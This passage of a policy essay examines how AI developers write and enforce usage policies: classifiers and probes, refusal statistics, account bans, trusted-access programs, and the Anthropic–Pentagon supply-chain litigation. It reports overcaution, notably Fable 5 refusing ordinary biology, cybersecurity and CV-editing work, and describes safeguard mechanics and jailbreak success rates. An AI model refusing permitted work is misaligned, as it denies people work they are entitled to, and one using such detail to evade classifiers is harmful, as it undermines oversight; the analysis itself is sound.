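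Anthropic had also seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Its existing rules against this were scattered across several sections, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns.

Anthropic describes most of the changes to its usage policy as clarifications, but some went further. Rijo found that Anthropic had dropped a ban on targeting voters with personalised messages and had taken automatically generated news off the high-risk list. Anthropic also used to penalise customers if it "learned" of a violation, and can now do so if it suspects one. A customer who read only the announcement's summary could easily underestimate how much had changed.

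### Arguments for and against private lists

The strongest argument for private lists is that developers see misuse early and can respond quickly. Anthropic published its revision on 8 October 2026 and put it into force five weeks later, while the EU needed about nine months for its two new bans on sexual images. One of Anthropic's new rules forbids customers from setting up networks of seemingly independent websites to influence AI systems' answers. Few legislators would have thought of such a rule, and if the company gets it wrong, it can correct it as quickly as it wrote it.

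Private lists can also be more detailed because developers know their own products well. For example, Anthropic can distinguish a robot that carries out Claude's commands directly from one whose operator checks them first, and exempt the second from its rules on physical actions.

Developers alone decide what counts as acceptable, as Klyman points out, and no voter or parliament has given them that task. They have good reason to listen to paying customers, but a job applicant whom an employer ranks with Claude is not a customer. If the employer fails to have a qualified person review the ranking, the applicant probably could not sue over it, because the employer made that promise to Anthropic.

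Developers also use their policies to protect their business. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output, including scores and corrections, to train models meant as substitutes for its own. It argues that such training could transfer dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. The concern is reasonable for powerful models, but the ban applies equally to rivals with excellent safeguards.

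Some of the rules are also vague. Anthropic now prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that the announcement sets no precise threshold, though it exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The consequences are mild so far, because Anthropic's main response is to let Claude end the conversation. Vagueness matters more to a business that could lose its account. OpenAI lets customers appeal, but it decides the appeals itself.

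Outsiders may find it hard to check whether the rules work. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. Both companies have to stop attackers from posing as researchers, but an honest researcher then needs permission from the company whose product she wants to criticise. Klyman warned that strict enforcement could keep such researchers out.

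Private rule-making is easiest to defend when nearly everyone agrees that a use is harmful and the main difficulty is keeping up with new methods, as with fake reviews. It is harder to defend on questions that divide the public, such as how political campaigns may use AI. OpenAI bans political campaigning, while Anthropic has just lifted its ban on personalised targeting of voters. A campaign's options therefore depend partly on which company it buys from, and either company can change its rules before the next election.

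### Licences after the download

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to a collection of health models that developers can download and adapt. Among other things, it forbids using the models for illegal or malicious activities or to infringe anyone's rights. The restrictions also apply to models derived from Google's, and developers must not allow others to violate them.

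On paper, Google's policy for its health models is as strict as the one for its online services. But once a clinic has copied a health model to its own computer, Google can no longer scan the clinic's requests or cut off its access, so Google would have to learn of a violation from a complaint, a news report or the product itself.

To enforce its model licence, Google would have to identify the user and show that the output came from its model rather than a similar one. If it succeeded, it could end the licence and sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. A court order might stop a company with an office and a bank account, but it will do little against an anonymous user in another country. Ending the licence also does not delete the user's copy of the model. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, since they are produced by a training process rather than written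 by a person.

The problem grows as people modify the model and pass it on. By early 2024, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence, according to figures that Klyman cites. Someone who downloads a later version of a model may never have seen or agreed to the original terms. If someone removes the licence file or trains the model to stop refusing requests, everyone who copies that version gets it without that restriction.

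Rules are also harder to change when people have their own copies of a model. Anthropic can email its customers about a change and suspend those who ignore it. Google reserves the right to update its policy for the health models, but it may have no address for someone who got a copy from a third party, and that copy still works as it did before the update.

Licence terms still influence companies that have lawyers and could be harmed by a violation. A hospital group planning to build a product on a health model will probably read the terms, because a violation could come to light in a lawsuit or if another company tries to buy the group. The terms can also help the developer show a regulator which uses it did not intend.

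## How developers detect and block prohibited uses

When a model runs on a developer's own servers, the developer can enforce its usage policy in stages, from refusals by the model to a ban on the account. Each stage relies on different information, so one may catch a prohibited use that another misses, though some get past all of them.

### Refusals by the model

A model receives the conversation and the instructions of the business that built the product, but it can't check what the user tells it. Someone who writes "I have permission to test this network" could be a security consultant or a thief. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single model, which Anthropic released in September 2026 with two levels of safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

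The table shows how often recent Claude models handled prohibited requests safely and how often they refused permitted ones. Anthropic (2026) published the coding and election results in October. It ran the general and coding tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

| Model and test | Prohibited requests handled safely | Permitted requests turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, general test, no standing instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
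| Fable 5.1, general test, with claude.ai's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Haiku 4.5, coding | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| Haiku 5.5, coding | 84.3% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5, elections | 100% | 0.33% |

The general test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 failed on about one prohibited request in 19, slightly more often than other recent Claude models, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use, so some of these failures are debatable. The instructions that Anthropic gives the model on claude.ai, its consumer service, cut failures by more than 90%. A business that builds its own product writes its own instructions and may not get the same benefit.

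For the coding test, Anthropic ran 61 prohibited requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, ten times each. Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than Haiku 5.5 but refused only 81% of the prohibited requests, so greater capability does not by itself make a model better at refusing.

The rate of needless refusals can depend heavily on what people ask. In Anthropic's general test, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of permitted requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), an outside test of how Claude models respond to biological sequences, found that Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxins but also with 38% of harmless sequences. Part of the difference between 0.59% and 38% may come from Anthropic's production filters, which were off in the company's own test. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, refusing 76% of toxins and 7% of harmless sequences, while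 the older Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. According to the paper, a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a toxin, since it may be avoiding the whole subject.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both directions, with fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Developers add classifiers because they can adjust them without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model writes an answer, a probe uses a simple formula to turn the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds little computation and Anthropic can run it on every exchange.

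If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, a small language model trained to recognise harmful content. The classifier reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and blocks the answer if the total is too high.

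Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The version that Anthropic published in early 2025 had refused 0.38%. Anthropic says the new version adds only about 1% to the computation required.

These classifiers are trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not stop a request to write fake reviews or analyze a job applicant's face, because nobody trained them to detect those uses. A developer needs a different classifier for each kind of misuse and has to decide which kinds justify the expense and the wrongly blocked requests.

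Anthropic built a similar system for cyberattacks. The classifier can't distinguish attackers from defenders, so it relies partly on the fact that defenders tend to have their software's source code, the form in which programmers write it, while attackers often don't. Fable 5.1 helps anyone look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same search in a compiled program, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic accepts that this rule also blocks some people who have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

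Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber requests. They block less defensive coding than the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5, but more than those on Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

Anthropic detects known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of those images. Anthropic says this method produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it made to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. New images have no fingerprint on file, so Anthropic also uses a classifier, which led to another 2,018 reports.

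People who try to get past these defences sometimes succeed, but classifiers raised the share of attempts that failed from 14% to over 95% in a test that Anthropic published in 2025. An updated classifier stopped a known technique in over 99% of cases in July 2026, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

### Who gets blocked by mistake

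An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry test but 26% of those from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so the errors came partly from the classifier's limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

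The problem of blocking harmless requests returned on a larger scale with stronger models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model-testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.

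The complaints were often about ordinary work. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user reported that it would not edit a security architect's CV. Such anecdotes don't establish how frequent these errors were, but Anthropic evidently thought there were too many. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

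Anthropic also reduced the effect of mistaken blocks. On most of its services, when a classifier flags a request to Fable, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a student with a harmless biology question still gets a decent answer. But the switch can cause confusion in longer jobs. On Agents' Last Exam, it happened in the middle of tasks, and the system recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

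Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In an apology quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower because nobody can probe them, and that making them visible would cause more false alarms for a time. It decided that users should know anyway. This seems right, since a researcher might otherwise publish results without knowing that a safeguard had changed them.

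### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 950 prohibited requests and about 100,000 permitted ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Let *p* be the share of requests that are prohibited, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When prohibited requests are this rare, a better catch rate hardly helps. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000, only 1% of its flags would be right. Cutting false flags to 0.01% of permitted requests would raise that share to about 9%.

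A further review helps much more because prohibited requests are far more common among flagged requests. Suppose a larger classifier rechecks every flag and keeps 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Human reviewers then check the remaining flags and keep 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| After this check | Prohibited requests flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
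|---|---|---|---|
| Initial classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Larger classifier | About 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Human reviewers | About 860 | About 50 | 94% |

The gain in accuracy comes with more missed requests, about 140 of the 1,000 prohibited ones by the end, compared with 50 after the initial classifier. The developer can catch some of these by making the initial classifier more sensitive, since a flag there only leads to another check. Anthropic does this with its probe, which escalates about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

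The table also depends on the checks making different mistakes. If the larger classifier were trained on the same examples and misclassified the same chemistry questions, it would confirm most of the wrong flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better.

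Most refusals can be errors even when a system refuses very few requests. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, 100 million requests would produce 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of those requests were prohibited, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. The 1,000 figure is hypothetical, since the number of prohibited requests in Anthropic's traffic is unknown, but more than 25,000 of the requests would have to be prohibited for most of the refusals to be correct.

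The acceptable rate of false flags depends on what the developer does with a flag. Blocking fifty answers wrongly for each one blocked correctly may be justified to keep someone from making a biological weapon, especially if an older model answers instead. The same ratio would be indefensible for closing accounts or reporting people to the police.

### Account monitoring and human review

A developer can look at a whole account to find misuse that no single request reveals. One flattering product review is harmless, but 5,000 reviews of the same product under different names suggest fraud.

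Looking at patterns across a user's requests also helps with false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted requests, a typical user who sends 1,000 a month will get one wrong flag on average. If the errors are independent, her chance of getting five or more is about 0.4%. Someone who sends 20 prohibited requests will get about 19 flags, so a threshold of five separates the two kinds of user fairly well. Among a million typical users, though, about 3,700 innocent people would still reach the threshold each month, which is a good reason not to ban users automatically when they reach it.

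A specialist who is wrongly flagged once is more likely to be wrongly flagged again. If a classifier wrongly flags 26% of a chemist's questions, the chemist would reach five flags after about 20 requests. Account monitoring could make things worse for the people classifiers already block most often, unless someone reviews what they are asking.

Human reviewers can notice that a chemist's questions follow a published course, or that a supposed novelist keeps asking for exact quantities. But they usually have only the account's records, which might not show that a recruiter's video came from a job interview.

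Monitoring also works less well when a business puts the model inside its own product. Requests from thousands of people may arrive through one account, and the developer may be unable to tell which of them came from the same person. Reports from outsiders can sometimes supply the missing information, since the person reporting may have seen a scam email or fake website that the developer hasn't. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system for users' reports alongside automated detection.

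### Warnings, bans and appeals

When Anthropic finds a violation, it can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Its latest figures show a steep rise in bans. The 2025 appeal figures come from the campaign group No AI Lockout, which took them from Anthropic's published data.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
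| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold in half a year. More users, more fake accounts and stricter detection could each explain part of the increase. The totals are also a poor measure of prohibited uses, because Anthropic closes accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from a country it does not serve (Anthropic).

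The appeals don't show how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period. Someone who runs fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may not know how to or may switch to another company. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more carefully. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users can only submit a form and then hear nothing back. At least 42,000 people or businesses lost their accounts in early 2026 and then got them back, but the published totals don't show how long they waited.

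### Age checks

A developer can also base its rules on who is asking. For example, some content is acceptable for adults but not for children. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies its limits for users under 18 more consistently than the previous model. The model can apply those limits only if it has some indication of the user's age.

Asking for a date of birth is easy, but a child can lie. Software can estimate age from a photo or from the way someone writes, but it mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children. If it mistook 2% of adults for children, a service with 100 million adult users would wrongly restrict two million of them. Those adults would need a way to prove their age, probably with an identity document. An identity check is the most reliable method, but it requires every adult to give up some privacy to protect a minority of users.

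### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Under trusted access, the developer checks who the user is, because requests for professional work can look the same as criminal ones. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, needs the same help as a criminal.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
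|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised attacks on systems, writing tools that exploit flaws | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

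An individual applicant must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must provide proof of the organisation's security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test beforehand, and evidence of its members' skills, such as certificates or published research. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

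Approval does not remove every limit. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference in every tier, and the safeguards on biology stay in place. Members may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

The permission covers security work on the member's own systems and independent research into flaws that the member reports responsibly. A firm that wants to test its clients' systems needs separate approval. Even with that approval, the firm can't offer a product in which customers write their own prompts, because Anthropic would have verified the firm but not the people using the model.

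Verified accounts are also worth stealing, so Anthropic requires multi-factor login, which takes more than a password. From 15 December 2026, even users in the lowest tier must use a phishing-resistant kind and stop using long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April it was expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs. Members can request higher tiers if they provide more proof that they are defenders (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*).

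OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. OpenAI applied this principle more strictly to Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. In September it announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first, and warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). It planned to extend these features to more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

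OpenAI asks companies applying for Trusted Access for Cyber who they are and how they will use the model, and requires them to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI states in the application form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. A verified employee could still use the model to commit a crime, but verification gives the developer someone to pursue. It also lets the developer block fewer requests for attack tools, because a much larger share of those requests is legitimate if most of the people making them are vetted professionals.

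### Trusted access for biology

Developers have been slower to allow access for biology research. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of their organisation, and the research must fit the institution's mission. On the program's page, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

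In August 2026, Anthropic was still blocking professional biology and drug development questions on its Fable models, so biologists had to use its less capable Opus models. It had just enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it was developing with the US government. By September, Anthropic was using the program to give vetted users access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards.

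Developers are understandably cautious about biology because a virus can't be recalled once it is released, whereas a company can patch a software flaw after it learns of an attack. But the restrictions also hinder scientists whose work is useful precisely because it deals with dangerous organisms. A vaccine researcher, for example, has to ask about viruses, and she can't reword her questions to hide that.

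### Who is left out

Public reputation seems to make verification easier. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved about three hours later. The newsletter calls the original block correct. It also suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published articles, conference talks or a firm with customers. That is only an impression from early cases, but it is consistent with Anthropic's current rules, which state that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

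Students, self-taught researchers and people who publish under a pseudonym have less evidence to support an application. Individuals can now get Defense Access with an identity document, which partly answers this objection, but they can't apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers.

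Anthropic may reject some applicants because of where they are or whom they serve. It considers the legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable for a tool that can break into computers, but they mean that a defender in a country Anthropic distrusts may have to protect a hospital with weaker tools than the attackers use. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic makes the decision and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

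### What the checks cost in privacy

Automatic screening affects everybody, but it reveals little if the software only computes a score and discards it. It is more intrusive for a person to read the conversation. In the worked example, human reviewers who checked all the initial classifier's flags would read about 100,000 innocent requests to find 950 prohibited ones. If the larger classifier checked the flags first, they would read about 1,000. A second automated check therefore protects privacy as well as saving staff time, and developers should add it before they let people read flagged conversations.

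Account monitoring requires the developer to keep records, which can be sensitive even if nobody has done anything wrong, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. A stolen database of flagged conversations could be more damaging than one of ordinary conversations, because it would contain the messages that look worst out of context.

Trusted access places the heaviest demands on users. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it requires human review of automated flags. A security team's conversations may describe flaws that its company has not yet fixed, so an attacker who obtained them would learn how to break in. The arrangement still seems fair for a few thousand professionals who choose to apply and get powerful tools in return, but it would be much harder to justify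 for everyone who asks a chatbot about a password.

Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models. They can use the cyber programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping any of their data. This protects their secrets but removes the record Anthropic would need to discover misuse by their employees. Anthropic is working on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

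## Who sets the limits when the customer is a government

A government can write a prohibited-use list for its own agencies. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which included such a list for the US military and intelligence services. It forbade agencies to use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. Agencies also had to keep a human involved in any action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework separately listed "high-impact" uses, for which agencies had to test the system and assess its risks, though senior officials could waive these requirements.

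The framework did not ban autonomous weapons, and a president could easily undo it because it depended on presidential authority. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework and told officials to review policies made under that order. He did not expressly revoke the framework at the time, and its status in late 2026 is uncertain. The EU's AI Act is no substitute because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

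A supplier's contract may contain the only explicit ban on a particular military use. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in a dispute over two such bans for most of 2026.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025 under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides dispute little of this account.

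At first, the Pentagon did not treat those two limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

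In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language.

Six days earlier, US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that officials' public statements about the raid gave Anthropic good reason to ask whether the military had used its technology. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised the matter with Palantir, a defence contractor. The Pentagon later said that one reason it distrusted Anthropic was that an executive there had asked a contractor about a military operation. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials that the company did not object to the use of its technology in that operation.

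When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as a danger to national security with treating it as essential.

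Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying they were "very close".

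### The argument for each side

The Pentagon holds that the law and elected officials should decide how the military uses a tool, not the company that sells it. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *In Claude We Trust?*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He argues that the federal government, including Congress, should set the terms of war, and that no company should dictate them, least of all one with an ideological agenda and such a powerful technology. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

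Michael claims that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack cannot wait for the company to answer. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might change a future version of Claude to suit the company's moral views. According to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*, the Pentagon's lawyers told a court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

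Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, but argues that a supplier may decline to provide a product for uses the supplier considers unsafe. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Anthropic gives different reasons for the two bans, and its case for one is stronger.

The ban on autonomous warfare is mainly about reliability. Anthropic believes Claude makes too many mistakes to choose whom to kill, and it knows from its own testing how the model fails. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum crosswind on similar grounds, but an independent authority checks that limit, and no one did so for Anthropic's. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) points out that the US Navy's Phalanx gun has shot at incoming missiles without human direction since the 1980s. This does not refute Anthropic's position, because Phalanx has one narrow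 task and its record is little evidence of a language model's judgement.

The ban on mass surveillance depends more on a view about the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts can follow only a limited number of people through such data, but a model could profile everyone in it. The concern is serious, but Anthropic has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its better argument is that it need not take part in such surveillance until Congress updates the law.

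Schneier on Security instead concludes from the dispute that a company's refusal is a weak barrier, because the government can buy from someone else, and that the United States needs stronger democratic institutions. That seems right in the long term, but it doesn't settle what a supplier should do in the meantime.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes against Anthropic. Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under it, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, in a federal district court in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly, and disputes under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

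On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures challenged in her court. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court did not rule on the merits. The judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*), and they agreed to hear it quickly.

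Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The table compares the two decisions. Its account of the D.C. Circuit decision comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Question | San Francisco, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
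| Does openly insisting on limits count? | No, the law is about covert acts | It can, and good motives do not matter |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated for public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

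#### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the Pentagon had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the same time. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin saw no sign that officials had considered milder measures, though the statute requires them to.

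Lin also quoted Michael's memorandum, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk, and Hegseth's public accusation that the company was arrogant. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

#### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

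Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had stressed that it can't turn Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using a model "trapped in amber".

The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (quoted in Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The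 agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but the majority did not need to find bad faith, because a model that refuses a legitimate order can endanger soldiers whatever its maker intended.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority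 for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

Henderson's warning seems hard to rebut. Nearly all software has limits, and on the majority's reading, a supplier that refuses to remove one has a product that may deny the military a function. The secretary must still find a significant risk to national security, but the judges gave him wide discretion in making that finding.

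#### What remains open

The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the judges reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted.

Neither court decided whether it would be lawful to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, or whether Anthropic is right that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare. They also did not decide whether the government can force a company to supply a model without its restrictions, since Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lin regarded the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor as undisputed, and the litigation was about what else the Pentagon could do to a vendor that refused.

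On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November.

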